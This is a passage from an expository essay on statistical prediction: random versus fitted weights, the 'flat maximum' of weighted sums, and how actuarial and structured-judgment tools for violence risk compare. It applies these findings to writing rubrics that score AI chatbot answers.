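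Yu and Kuncel combined the seven scores using random positive weights in two ways. The consistent version applied one set of weights to every candidate, while the inconsistent version drew a new set for each candidate. They ran each version 10,000 times and averaged the results.

| How the seven scores were combined | Company A (231 people) | Company B, 1980s (195) | Company B, 1989–99 (421) |
|---|---|---|---|
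| Psychologists' overall rating | .17 | .16 | .13 |
| New random weights for each candidate | .09 | .16 | .12 |
| Same random weights for everyone | .18 | .34 | .24 |
| Simple sum | .19 | .33 | .22 |
| Regression weights, tested on the same people | .25 | .40 | .30 |

Random weights reflect no knowledge of what matters in a manager, yet applying the same random weights to every candidate was twice as accurate as drawing new ones for each. At Company B, all 10,000 of the consistent random rules beat the psychologists, whose overall ratings were barely better than drawing new random weights for each candidate. At Company A, 77% of the consistent rules beat the psychologists.

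Each sample pooled the work of 23 to 30 psychologists, and Yu and Kuncel had too few cases to analyze each psychologist separately. Two psychologists who each applied their own weights consistently would look inconsistent in this analysis if their weights differed. That may partly explain why the gap is so much wider here than in the reviews, which compare each judge with a rule that copies that judge. A shared rule removes disagreement between judges as well as each judge's own inconsistency. This is encouraging for rubrics, which many graders can share.

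### When consistency makes things worse

All of this assumes that the items predict the outcome. A consistent rule has accuracy G·Rₑ, so if the items are unrelated to the outcome, Rₑ is zero and so is the accuracy. If the judge has the direction of the important items wrong, G is negative and consistency does harm. If Goldberg's psychologists had a G of −.2, with everything else unchanged, their accuracy would be about −.03 and their models' accuracy would be −.09, so the noise in their ratings would have reduced the harm to patients.

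Armstrong gives a real example of useful noise. Experiments have found that reviewers for academic journals are biased against surprising new findings, so he suggests that researchers with such a finding should hope for unreliable reviewers.

Other experts have relied on poor predictors without knowing it. In a study from 1917, experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the later harvest and agreed with one another quite well. A formula that closely reproduced their ratings correlated only weakly with the actual yield, because the experts gave too much weight to the length of the ear. In another study, fifteen psychiatrists predicted which of 40 mental patients would become violent. They relied heavily on suspiciousness, which correlated .49 with their predictions and −.03 with actual assaults, although previous assaults did predict new ones.

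The one failure in Armstrong's count of 11 studies follows the same pattern. Interviewers for the Israeli military rated how likely conscripts were to succeed. Models of the interviewers' judgments predicted later disciplinary trouble slightly worse than the interviewers did (.216 against .230). The interviewers favored independent-minded conscripts, and the models applied that preference more consistently, but there is no obvious reason why independence should keep a soldier out of trouble.

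In these cases people found the bad items by looking at harvests, assaults and disciplinary records. The corn experts agreed with each other, so checking for agreement would not have revealed the bad items.

Besides catching mistakes, outcome records can also help decide which measures to use and whether to add or subtract them. In Goldberg's data, equal weights on all 11 scales of the personality test correlated .34 with the diagnoses. A formula he had derived earlier from outcomes adds three of the scales, subtracts two and ignores the other six. It correlated .44, close to the .46 for the best possible weights. Because the formula gives its five scales equal weight, its advantage over the equal-weight rule comes from the choice of scales and their directions.

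A study of life insurance agents had a similar result. Sixteen sales managers predicted which agents would succeed, and a consensus model of the managers was no more accurate than their combined forecasts. A unit-weighted rule did better than the managers' models, but its items were chosen using a regression on actual sales success.

### Items that somebody had already checked

Dawes, defending crude weights, repeats the conclusion of his earlier paper with Corrigan that the trick is to choose the right variables and then add them up. Harford (2026) makes the same point in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, writing that expertise is "smuggled into the choice of variables".

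In the following studies from Dawes's table, the rules with random weights combined items that were already known to predict the outcome, or that did so by design. The scales in the personality test measure how closely a person's answers resemble those of patients with a known disorder, so somebody had compared answers with diagnoses before any of the 29 psychologists saw a profile. Dawes describes the ten measures in the grades studies as predictive of academic success. In the ellipse study, the experimenters had calculated each ellipse's worth from the features they showed to the judges.

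Goldberg argued that if models of the judge beat the judge where outcomes are known, we can reasonably expect them to do so elsewhere. Camerer went further and wrote that one can apply the method "blindly" where outcome information is missing or vague. They may be right that the model will beat the judge. If the judge has some valid idea of the task, a model that applies it more consistently will usually do a bit better. But beating the judge doesn't show that the judge's idea was valid.

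Experts may also judge worse where outcomes are missing. Armstrong says that experts' judgments tend to be valid when the experts get good feedback, and an expert who never learns what happened gets none. In the learning experiments that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, being told the right answer after each case didn't reliably help people, but information about how the items relate to the outcome did. Supplying that information also requires outcome records.

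Dawes thought crude rules were worth using even when there is no outcome to fit them to. His example is admitting students who will achieve "professional self-actualization", which nobody can define well or measure until 20 years later. Test scores, college grades and letters of recommendation probably all predict it, so he suggests adding them up. The alternative is to combine the same three things by intuition, and people who do that have no better way of knowing whether they matter.

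Dawes's most practical example is the choice of a bullet for the Denver police. In 1974 the police wanted ammunition with more stopping power, and opponents said the proposed bullet would cause worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers which qualities mattered and had ballistics experts rate each bullet on them. They weighted the qualities equally because the policymakers couldn't agree on weights. The winning bullet was rated better than the existing one on both stopping power and injury, and the city council adopted it. People build AI rubrics in a very similar way. Dawes presents the case as a success, but he reports no count of injuries before and after the change. The evidence that the bullet was better consists of the experts' ratings, which had some physics behind them.

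The older evidence supports two claims about rules without fitted weights. The first is that a fixed rule removes the noise that comes from combining items differently each time. A developer can confirm this without outcome data by scoring the same answers twice. The second is that the rule will predict well if its items are related to the outcome in the directions the experts assumed. Confirming this requires outcome data, either for the rule itself or from earlier research on the same items.

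Some rubric items can borrow their validity in this way. Doctors know that a drooping face can signal a stroke, even if it passes, because researchers followed patients who had the symptom. An item that rewards a chatbot for telling the user to call emergency services relies on that research. But the research concerns what happens to patients who get treatment, not whether a worried son or daughter who reads the chatbot's advice will call. That may depend on items such as "uses plain language", which the physician in the earlier example gave 3 of 24 points.

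## Why do exact weights matter so little, and under what conditions?

In most of Dawes's data sets, equal weights predicted new cases about as well as weights fitted to outcomes, or better. One reason is that two rules that add up the same items in the same directions usually put cases in nearly the same order, even if their weights are quite different. The other is that fitted weights are only estimates, and can be poor ones when there are few cases to learn from. Both reasons hold only under certain conditions, which a rubric can easily fail to meet.

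### Comparing two weighted sums

Suppose a rule puts several items on a common scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and adds them up using a set of weights w. Call the best possible weights v. These are the weights that a regression would find if it had unlimited outcome data. The correlation between the two totals is

r = v′Rw / √(v′Rv · w′Rw)

where R is the table of correlations between the items. To calculate v′Rw, pair every item in the first total with every item in the second, multiply the two weights by the correlation between the two items, and add up the results. This gives the covariance of the two totals. Their variances, v′Rv and w′Rw, come from the same procedure. So the formula is the usual definition of a correlation, applied to two weighted sums.

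Suppose three items each correlate .5 with the others. The best weights, v, are 3, 2 and 1, but the rule's weights, w, are all 1. For v′Rw, pairing each item with itself gives 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, and pairing different items gives .5 × 12 = 6, for a total of 12. Similarly, v′Rv is 14 + 11 = 25 and w′Rw is 3 + 3 = 6. The correlation between the two weighted scores is 12/√(25 × 6) = .980.

A rule's accuracy is the accuracy of the best weighted sum multiplied by G, the lens model equation's term for the correlation between the two sets of predictions. If G is about .98 for equal weights and the best weights predict the outcome with a correlation of .45, equal weights predict it with a correlation of .44.

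Other mistakes matter more. The table gives the correlation between the rule's total and the best total for each of four mistakes at three degrees of overlap between the items.

| Mistake in the rule | Items correlated .5 | Items uncorrelated | Items correlated −.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights when the best are 3, 2 and 1 | .980 | .926 | .805 |
| Omits one of three equally important items | .943 | .816 | .617 |
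| Omits the most important item when the best weights are 3, 2 and 1, and weights the others equally | .866 | .567 | .093 |
| Adds an item that it should subtract (best weights 1, 1 and −1) | .577 | .333 | .192 |

Getting the weights wrong by a factor of up to three does less damage than leaving out an item, and much less than scoring an item in the wrong direction. All three errors do more damage when the items overlap less.

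The reason is easier to see in a special case. If every pair of items has the same correlation ρ and the rule uses equal weights, the formula simplifies to

r = 1 / √(1 + c² · (1 − ρ) / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

where k is the number of items and c is the standard deviation of the best weights divided by their mean. Because c is squared, small differences between the best weights hardly count. If they typically differ from their average by 10%, equal weights lose only about half of 1% of the accuracy, even with uncorrelated items. Accuracy therefore has a flat maximum, like a hill with a broad top, where a few steps in any direction barely change the height.

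Positive correlations between items make exact weights matter even less, because each item partly stands in for the others. With 20 items, best weights spread evenly from 1 to 10, and a correlation of .2 between items, equal-weight scores correlate .978 with the best rule's scores. With uncorrelated items, that correlation is .886, and adding more items doesn't raise it.

The formula assumes that the items are on a common scale, and rubric items usually aren't. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no item is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of answers that satisfy it. An item's effective weight is its points times this standard deviation. If 98% of answers satisfy a 10-point item, its effective weight is 10 × .14 = 1.4. A 3-point item that half the answers satisfy has an effective weight of 1.5. In the stroke example, "uses plain language" could separate the answers as much as "tells the user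 to call emergency services now", even though a physician gave it less than a third of the points. The few answers that failed the emergency item would still lose many points.

### From Wilks to fungible weights

In *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables when there is no dependent variable* (1938), the statistician Wilks looked for a way to weight items in mental tests without an outcome to fit the weights to, which is also the position of someone writing a rubric for chatbot answers. He proved that with enough positively correlated items, almost any weighted combination of them gives essentially the same result. The simplified formula leads to the same conclusion, since the term under the square root that depends on c shrinks toward zero as k grows, provided ρ is positive.

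Interest revived after Dawes and Corrigan found in 1974 that even random weights matched or beat human judges. A year later, Einhorn and Hogarth worked out how badly equal weights could do. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, gives their result for items that all have the same correlation with each other:

lowest possible r = √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

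Equal weights do worst when only one of the items matters. Even then, with three items correlated .5 with each other, equal weights still correlate .82 with the best rule. The correlation falls to .61 with ten items correlated .3, and to .32 with ten uncorrelated items. These lower limits assume that every item is weighted in the right direction.

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, asked whether almost any rule beats people because they are so bad at combining information, or because some property of weighted sums makes the weights unimportant. His answer was the second, as the subtitle, "It Don't Make No Nevermind", suggests. Building on work by Bert Green, Wainer started with a single item whose true weight is .9. Using a different weight reduces the share of variance explained by the square of the error, so any weight from .8 to 1.0 reduces it by at most .01.

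Wainer then supposed that there are k uncorrelated items whose true weights are spread evenly between .25 and .75. He concluded that giving each item a weight of .5 loses, on average, less than k/96 of the outcome's variance, or about 2.1% for two items. This figure, which McClelland repeats, is half the correct value because Wainer's integral leaves out the division by the width of the range. The average squared error from setting a weight to .5 is 1/48, so the loss for two items is about 4.2% of the variance, when the best weights explain about 54%. This loss is still modest, but the theorem applies only to a handful of uncorrelated items, since four of them with weights of .5 would already explain all of the variance.

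Wainer recommended scoring the items in the right direction, discarding those whose direction is unclear, standardizing the rest and adding them up. He noted that this works well even without a usable outcome measure. Green commented that test makers had been doing much the same since the Army Alpha, an intelligence test for American recruits in the First World War.

Dawes credits the name "flat maximum" to von Winterfeldt and Edwards. The flatness was a nuisance for people who wanted to learn which of several models was right, because quite different models fit about equally well. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) argues that the flatness is useful in practice, because an organization can choose whichever scoring system is cheap to build and easy to use.

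*Fungible weights in multiple regression* (Waller, 2008) shows that with three or more items, infinitely many sets of weights explain exactly the same amount of variance. Waller calls these weights fungible, meaning interchangeable. In the three-item example with best weights of 3, 2 and 1, the weights (1, 1, 1), (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 1, 0) all correlate about .98 with the best rule. These sets differ in which item counts most and whether the last one counts at all. *Locating the extrema of fungible regression weights* (Waller and Jones) gives methods for finding the interchangeable weights closest to the fitted ones and farthest from them.

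Because exact weights matter so little, a rubric can predict well even if its writer guessed the points. For the same reason, good predictions don't show that the points reflect how much each item matters. If a rubric that gives "asks about timing" 5 points and "explains the danger" 6 predicts patients' outcomes, a rubric with those points swapped would probably predict them about equally well.

### How much data regression needs

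So far we have assumed that the best weights are known. In practice a regression has to estimate them from a sample, and a few unusual cases can pull the estimates far from the true values. Equal weights avoid this problem because they are not estimated from the sample.

Minimally Sufficient's *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Prediction"* (2018), a statistics blog post, describes the choice between equal and fitted weights as a trade-off between bias and variance. Equal weights are biased, since the true weights are almost never equal, but they don't vary from sample to sample. When data are scarce and noisy, avoiding the variance is worth accepting the bias.

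Researchers disagree widely about how much data regression needs before its weights predict better than simple ones. Dawes put the threshold at 15 or 20 cases per item, based on simulations and mathematical work by several others. In one of those simulations, Schmidt found that regression wasn't superior until there were at least 200 cases. In *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions* (2004), Dana and Dawes drew samples from large real and artificial data sets, set the weights in each sample by several methods, and tested them on the full set. They advised against using regression weights for prediction with 100 or fewer cases per item, unless the error was extremely small by social science standards.

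*Simpler Isn't Better*, a partial replication of that study, found that equal weights can perform quite differently when the simulations stay within ranges plausible for social science. It recommends keeping regression unless researchers have strong prior knowledge of how the variables are related, which is rare.

A rough calculation explains much of the disagreement. Estimating k weights from n cases costs about (k − 1)(1 − Rₑ²)/n of the outcome's variance, where Rₑ is the accuracy of the best weighted sum. Equal weights cost Rₑ²(1 − G²), however many cases there are. The two costs are equal when

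n ≈ (k − 1)(1 − Rₑ²) / (Rₑ²(1 − G²))

and regression does better above that number. For the three correlated items with best weights of 3, 2 and 1, G² is .96, and the result depends heavily on how predictable the outcome is.

| Accuracy of the best weights (Rₑ) | Cases at which regression catches up | Cases per item |
|---|---|---|
| .70 | about 50 | 17 |
| .45 | about 200 | 66 |
| .30 | about 500 | 169 |

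So 15 cases per item can be enough in one setting, and 100 can be too few in another. If the three items were uncorrelated, equal weights would be a worse approximation, and in the middle row regression would catch up with them at about 55 cases instead of 200.

Ayres (2020), in *A Monte Carlo Analysis of Ordinary Least Squares Versus Equal Weights*, provides a check on this calculation. He created ten artificial populations of a million cases, each with four items, and drew 1,000 samples from each population at sample sizes of 150 and 200. He set the weights in each sample and tested them on the whole population. Where the four items were equally good predictors and correlated .3, regression should, by the calculation, lose about .016 of the variance with 150 cases, and it lost .015.

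Equal weights predicted better in the four conditions with equally good items, and regression predicted better in the other 16. In one condition, with 150 cases and items that correlated .3 with each other, one item correlated .4 with the outcome and three correlated .2. Regression explained 15.8% of the variance and equal weights 13.1%, equivalent to correlations of .40 and .36. These results weaken the case for Wainer's advice to use equal weights nearly always. They count less against rubrics, since few rubric writers have 150 cases with known outcomes.

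The blog post suggests that because a modeler's first job is to evaluate the model, someone with only a few outcomes should use them all for testing and fit weights once there are more data. A hospital with outcomes for 100 patients would learn more by checking whether a rubric predicts them at all than by adjusting its points.

### Where the weights start to matter

The flat maximum depends on five conditions. The rule must get the direction of every item right, the items should correlate positively, and no crucial item can be missing. The value of a case must be roughly the sum of its parts, with no item that it must satisfy. The relations between the items must also stay the same, so the population of cases can't change.

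Goldberg's data don't meet the condition about directions, since two of the personality scales that equal weights add should be subtracted. Even an item that goes up with the outcome may need a negative weight. In one of Ayres's populations, two strong items correlate .5 with the outcome, two weak ones correlate .1, and every pair of items correlates .5. The best weights are .52 for each strong item and −.28 for each weak one. Because the weak items are only slightly related to the outcome but share a lot with the strong items, subtracting them removes some of the strong items' irrelevant content.

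An item associated with good outcomes can have a negative best weight, which statisticians call suppression. In one population where this happens, equal weights have an accuracy of .38, weighting each item by its own correlation with the outcome gives .53, and the best weights give .68. Waller and Jones (2010), in *Correlation Weights in Multiple Regression*, found that the success of correlation weights depends especially on how strongly the items overlap and how the weights line up with that overlap. Five of the eight populations in which Ayres's items were unequally good have at least one negative best weight, which explains some of regression's largest advantages. An expert would be unlikely to guess that an item associated with good outcomes should lose points, and Wainer detects the problem by running a regression, which requires outcome data.

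A missing item can do serious harm even when the weights on the others are perfect. Changing APACHE-II's weights, for example, could not have supplied what the intensive care doctors learned at the bedside. The harm is greatest when the missing item overlaps little with the rest. In the three-item table, omitting the most important item leaves a correlation of .866 if the items correlate .5, but only .567 if they are unrelated. Other items are unlikely to reflect a dangerous drug interaction in an otherwise excellent answer.

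For some requirements, other merits can't make up for a failure. Suppose a rubric has ten yes-or-no items, and answers satisfy each one half the time, independently of the others. An answer that fails the first item is worth nothing, and one that satisfies it is worth one point for each of the other nine items it satisfies. A simple count of satisfied items correlates only .57 with an answer's worth. The best weighted sum, which correlates .95, gives the first item nine times the weight of any other.

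Adding can approximate milder interactions, as it did for the ellipses, but it is a bad way to enforce a requirement. In the stroke example, the emergency item would need more than 22 points, instead of 10, to guarantee that every answer that satisfied it outscored every answer that didn't. It would be simpler to fail any answer that doesn't tell the user to call for help, and score the rest.

### Choosing among good options

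McClelland challenges the condition that items correlate positively. He accepts the mathematics of equal weights but argues that it applies to predicting outcomes across a whole range of cases, not to choosing the best one. An admissions committee can easily choose between an applicant with high test scores and grades and one with low test scores and grades. The hard choices involve applicants who are strong on one measure and weak on the other. Once the committee discards every applicant whom someone else matches or beats on both measures, a higher score on one always comes with a lower score on the other among those who remain.

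Other choices involve a trade-off from the start. For commuters, faster ways of traveling usually cost more. McClelland also describes a Massachusetts school board that had to divide a fixed budget among four subjects. The average correlation between the amounts was −.33, the lowest possible for four items. An equally weighted sum is useless here because the amounts always add up to the same total.

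McClelland also reexamines the Denver police bullets, which Dawes had presented as a success for equal weights. The correlation between stopping power and safety was −.98 when both were scored so that higher was better. Of the 80 bullets the experts rated, only three could rank first under any weighted sum of the two qualities. These were the best stopper, the safest bullet, and a compromise that scored .28 on stopping and .86 on safety. Equal weights pick the compromise. If the right weight for stopping power were 70%, the compromise would be worth .45 and the best stopper .70, so choosing by equal weights would lose about a third of the value.

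Dawes points out that all but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other bullet on the two qualities, so any weighting would have chosen one of those eight. This is a good reason to use some explicit rule. But the policymakers were arguing about how much injury to accept for more stopping power, and the choice among those eight depends on the answer. Giving both qualities the same weight produced a choice but did not resolve their disagreement.

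The losses aren't always so large. In a simpler example from McClelland, the options lie along a quarter circle, so a gain on one quality means a loss on the other. The best weights are .75 and .25. Equal weights explain only 12.4% of the variance in the options' true value, but the option they choose has 90% of the greatest possible value. Swapping the weights loses 40% of that value. The weights can be fairly imprecise if they put the qualities in the right order of importance. Any weight between .1 and .4 on the less important quality secures at least 95% of the greatest possible value.

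The Automobile Club of Southern California had set weights for 11 features of cars. Among 24 cars, the best by the club's weights scored 68 points. The car that came first under equal weights scored 59 by the club's weights. Weights based only on the rank order of the features put the same car first as the club's weights did. For rubrics, this favors a few broad categories, such as essential, important and optional, over both equal points and finely graded points, as long as the experts get the order right.

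Trade-offs between qualities can also appear when the population changes. Suppose two qualities are normally distributed among all applicants, correlate .5, and should be weighted 3 to 1. Equally weighted totals then correlate .96 with the best rule's totals. But among the tenth of applicants with the highest equally weighted totals, the two qualities correlate −.33, because someone who got in with a low score on one must have a high score on the other. The correlation between equally weighted totals and the best rule's totals falls to .82 in this group and .73 in the top hundredth.

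Someone who uses a rubric to compare a few excellent models, or to pick the best of many answers, is choosing within a group like this. A study that found the weights unimportant across a mix of good and bad answers wouldn't show whether they matter there. Training a model on the rubric can change the mix of answers further, because training favors whatever answers earn the most points.

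## In violence risk assessment, do outcome-fitted tools beat expert-built ones?

Forensic psychiatrists and psychologists often have to judge whether a prisoner or patient is likely to be violent after release. Some of the tools they use take their items and weights from records of which past offenders became violent again. Others use items that experts chose from the research literature, with no fitted weights. Researchers have tested both kinds on thousands of people, sometimes on the same people, and found that fitting adds almost no accuracy on average.

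### How the two tools work

The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, or VRAG, is an outcome-fitted rule. According to *Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide* (Rossegger, Endrass and colleagues, 2014), the VRAG's developers followed 618 violent offenders with mental disorders for an average of 6.8 years after their discharge from a psychiatric center in Penetanguishene, Ontario. They looked for characteristics that distinguished the people who faced new charges or convictions for violence from those who didn't. They then assigned points to each characteristic according to how far the reoffending rate among people who had it differed from the rate in the whole sample.

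The table shows seven of the 12 items. The State of Tennessee's staff scoring form, *Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide (SORAG)*, lists them all.

| Item | Lowest points | Highest points |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the Psychopathy Checklist, a scale for diagnosing psychopathic personality | −3 (under 10) | +12 (35 or more) |
| Age at the time of the offense | −5 (39 or older) | +2 (26 or younger) |
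| Problems in elementary school | −1 (none) | +5 (severe) |
| Lived with both parents until 16 | −2 (yes) | +3 (no) |
| Injury to the victim | −2 (death) | +2 (slight or none) |
| Schizophrenia | −3 (yes) | +1 (no) |
| Female victim | −1 (yes) | +1 (no) |

The last three items would surprise most people. Somebody with schizophrenia who killed a woman loses 6 points on them, while somebody without schizophrenia who slightly injured a man gains 4. An expert writing a list from experience would be unlikely to score them this way. The points only describe how people in the sample differed from one another. Patients with schizophrenia reoffended less often than the other violent patients at Penetanguishene, but that doesn't mean they are less violent than the general public.

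The total places a person in one of nine categories, and the developers published a probability of violent reoffending for each.

The HCR-20 is the best-known example of structured professional judgment, in which a guide specifies which items to consider and how to rate them, but the evaluator decides how to combine them. Its developers chose 20 items that the scientific and professional literature had linked to violence, and also consulted people who work in forensic mental health (Guy, 2008, *Performance Indicators of the Structured Professional Judgment Approach for Assessing Risk*). Ten "historical" items cover the past, including previous violence, substance use and psychopathy. Five "clinical" items cover the person's present state, such as negative attitudes and active symptoms of major mental illness. Five "risk management" items cover the future, such as whether the person has feasible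 plans and is likely to follow treatment.

Most of the research concerns the second version, from 1997. Challinor, Ogundalu and colleagues (2021), in *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20*, describe how a clinician is supposed to use it:

1. The clinician gathers information about the person, usually from files and an interview.
2. The clinician rates each item 0 if it is absent, 1 if it is possibly or less seriously present, and 2 if it is present.
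3. The clinician considers how the items fit together in this case, and gives a summary rating of low, moderate or high risk.

Guy adds that the summary rating should reflect how much each item matters for the person being assessed and how much intervention would be needed to prevent violence. The manual gives no cut-off scores and warns clinicians that "it makes little sense to sum the numbers of risk factors" and then sort people by the total.

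The third version, from 2013, divides the last step into several. The clinician decides which items are relevant to the person, explains why the person has been violent, imagines how it might happen again and plans how to prevent it. The clinician then gives separate ratings for future violence, serious physical harm and imminent violence.

An HCR-20 assessment therefore begins like a rubric, with separately scored items, and ends in a holistic judgment.

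### How accurate they are

In *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 50 studies of 10,460 people discharged from secure psychiatric hospitals in 12 countries. They pooled the results of independent tests with more than 100 patients. The table gives the AUC for violent reoffending. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended violently had scored higher than a randomly chosen person who didn't.

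| Tool | Studies | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCR-20, version 2 | 9 | .69 | .65 to .72 |
| HCR-20, historical items only | 3 | .72 | .65 to .79 |
| VRAG | 4 | .69 | .63 to .75 |
| Static-99 | 4 | .64 | .53 to .73 |

The Static-99 is also an actuarial tool, but it is designed to predict sexual offending, so its low figure for violence is weak evidence about outcome-fitted rules in general. It predicted sexual reoffending about as well (.66).

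The ten historical items did at least as well on their own as all 20 items. Only three studies tested the historical items separately, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Even so, there is no sign here that the items about the person's present and future made the predictions more accurate.

Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 studies as having a high risk of bias, mainly because of weak statistical analysis. In particular, only one study checked calibration, meaning whether the predicted rates of reoffending matched the actual ones. That omission matters a lot to a judge who wants to know how dangerous someone is, but less when comparing AUCs, which depend only on how a tool ranks people.

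These figures come from different groups of patients, so a tie could hide a real difference if one tool was tested on harder cases. Guy's review of 113 reports avoids this problem by including 44 comparisons in which researchers used both kinds of tool on the same people, 8,634 in all. Both the actuarial tools and the summed items of the structured professional judgment tools had an average AUC of .67. In ten comparisons that used the clinicians' summary ratings instead of the sums, the figures were .65 for the ratings and .63 for the actuarial tools.

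Two of the HCR-20's developers supervised Guy's dissertation, which might have biased the result. But Guy found that developers of structured professional judgment tools did not report better results than other researchers (.67 against .68).

Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, reviewed 73 samples with 24,847 people and nine widely used tools, five actuarial and four based on structured judgment. They found no evidence that the type of tool affected accuracy. The three reviews draw on some of the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent reviews would be.

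Neither kind of tool is very accurate. In a typical sample in Fazel and colleagues' review, 41% of the people whom the violence tools classified as moderate or high risk later committed a violent offense. Of those classified as low risk, 91% did not. The tools flagged 92% of the people who later became violent, but also 64% of those who didn't.

Outcome fitting gives the VRAG a probability for each category, which the HCR-20 lacks, but those probabilities have not been very accurate in new samples. Rossegger and colleagues scored 206 offenders in Zurich and followed them for seven years, replicating the original study as closely as they could. The VRAG ranked the offenders about as well as usual (AUC = .72), but its published probabilities were off by an average of 21 percentage points. They were clearly too high in five of the nine categories, so a court that relied on them would have overestimated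 the danger from many of these people.

The original sample also limits the VRAG's use. Under the instructions on Tennessee's form, staff do not give women a risk category, because research has not shown that the tool works for them.

### Tools against unaided judgment

The older evidence that either kind of tool is better than a clinician with no tool was weaker than its reputation. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, examined nine systematic reviews that had favored tools, none of which had directly compared tools with unaided judgment. Two-thirds of the 46 underlying studies of unaided judgment dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious flaws. Many used decisions such as whether to release a prisoner as a substitute for a recorded judgment of risk. Officials can release someone for reasons other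 than low risk, so a bad outcome doesn't show that they predicted badly.

Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) ran a better test in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, which pooled 31 studies that directly compared tools with unaided judgment, covering 45,673 judgments of risk. The tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unaided judgments did. The result held after the researchers allowed for bias in the studies, and it didn't depend on the population or on how the studies measured offending.

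The gap between people and tools may depend on how much feedback people get. The 2021 review describes an experiment by Dressel and Farid in which untrained people recruited online predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool. The participants learned whether they were right after each of their 50 predictions. Lin and colleagues ran a similar experiment without feedback, which is closer to clinical practice, and the tools did significantly better than the participants.

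Guy's review also suggests that a tool doesn't need fitted weights to beat unaided judgment. The structured professional judgment tools had an average AUC of .68, compared with .58 for unaided clinicians. However, only six samples included unaided clinicians, and the confidence interval for their average ran from .50, which is no better than chance, to .65.

### Adding up items that the manual says not to add

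Challinor and colleagues found 191 studies that used the second version of the HCR-20, and 92% of them relied on scores made by adding up the items. Most of the evidence for the HCR-20 therefore concerns a procedure that its manual tells clinicians not to follow.

That is awkward for clinicians but useful for studying rubrics. The sum of the 20 ratings is a mechanical combination of items that experts chose. Each item has the same range of points, and nobody fitted the weights to outcomes. Where this sum predicts as well as the VRAG, an expert-written rubric has matched an outcome-fitted rule.

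The studies that also recorded summary ratings can show whether clinicians would do better to follow the manual. In Guy's review, the average AUC was .69 for the summary ratings and .68 for the sums. The ratings had a much larger advantage in predicting physical violence, including sexual violence (.77 against .68), but the first figure comes from 9 samples and the second from 40, so the two sets of samples differed.

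Chevalier (2017), in *The Association Between Structured Professional Judgment Measure Total Scores and Summary Risk*, compared summary risk ratings with total scores in the same samples, asking researchers for unpublished figures where necessary. Across 69 samples (10,871 people), the average AUC was .701 for the summary ratings and .698 for the total scores. The difference was statistically significant in only eight samples.

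The results behind these averages vary a lot. Chevalier cites a review of the HCR-20 in psychiatric wards in which the summary ratings predicted aggression much better than the item sums. In another review, of tools for predicting sexual violence, the sum of an expert-built tool's items did as well as actuarial tools, while the summary rating did worse. On this evidence, neither the sum nor the summary rating is reliably better.

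Chevalier also found that, among people with the same sum, those with a higher summary rating had nearly twice the odds of the outcome (odds ratio 1.96). This seems to contradict the older finding that the part of an expert's judgment that a weighted sum can't reproduce has no predictive value.

But the sums in Chevalier's study gave every item the same weight. A clinician could beat such a sum using only the same 20 items, by giving more weight to a history of violence than to an unrealistic housing plan. A formula with better weights might do the same. So the result shows that clinicians know something the simple sum doesn't capture, but not whether that is insight into the individual or just a better set of weights.

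It is also unclear why holistic judgment does about as well as adding up the item scores here, when it did so badly elsewhere. Guy expects the two to agree fairly closely, since a person with more risk factors will usually get a higher rating. But the psychologists who assessed Yu and Kuncel's management candidates also scored the parts first, and their overall judgments did worse than a simple sum, so scoring the items first evidently doesn't guarantee a good overall judgment.

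### The argument for leaving the verdict to a clinician

Supporters of structured professional judgment mainly argue that the purpose of an assessment is to prevent violence, and that prediction is only part of that.

They argue first that the same item can matter a great deal for one person and hardly at all for another. In an invented case, a man has attacked people twice, both times after he stopped taking his medication and came to believe his neighbors were poisoning him. He has no history of crime or drug use, a steady job and a supportive family. If he has just told his nurse that he won't take any more pills, there may be a serious risk that he will attack someone, but he would score 2 on only a few of the 20 items. According to the third version's manual, as Chevalier quotes it, the evaluator should "tell a story about an individual" that explains the violence and suggests how to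 prevent another attack.

Second, they argue that a useful assessment should help staff decide what to do. Staff can't change whether a patient grew up with both parents or had trouble in elementary school, which together can move a VRAG score by 11 points, but they can treat symptoms and find out whether the patient has anywhere to live. Guy also argues that knowing a probability doesn't help anyone see which action would reduce it. Official guidance in Scotland reflects this view by permitting actuarial tools based on unchangeable facts only as part of a structured professional assessment.

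Quinsey and colleagues, who include developers of the VRAG, wrote in 1998 that actuarial methods are "too good and clinical judgment too poor" to mix the two, and that formulas should completely replace existing practice. The experiments in which people tried to improve on a formula's predictions about grades and baseball support this view. The man who stops his medication is a persuasive example of someone who needs an exception, but clinicians can also find persuasive reasons to make exceptions for people who turn out not to need them.

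In Chevalier's results, summary ratings, where clinicians were free to make exceptions, were about as accurate as the sums. The results therefore don't support the fear that judgment makes predictions worse. They also don't show much benefit from individual attention, beyond the modest information that the ratings add to the sum.

Few studies have tested the stronger claim that the HCR-20 helps prevent violence. Challinor and colleagues reviewed 206 papers and found only one whose design could show whether using the HCR-20 changed the rate of violence. None of the studies of the third version examined how clinicians imagine scenarios and plan to manage them, although these steps are central to the argument for using it.

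Supporters of expert-built tools such as the HCR-20 have a fair complaint about how researchers score them. If a clinician rates a patient as high risk, arranges closer supervision and so prevents an attack, a study of predictive accuracy counts the rating as a mistake. Successful prevention would make the HCR-20 look less accurate. This could also explain why its clinical and risk management items, which staff can act on, seem to add little to the historical ones. To test this, researchers would have to compare violence in hospitals that use the tool with violence in similar hospitals that don't.

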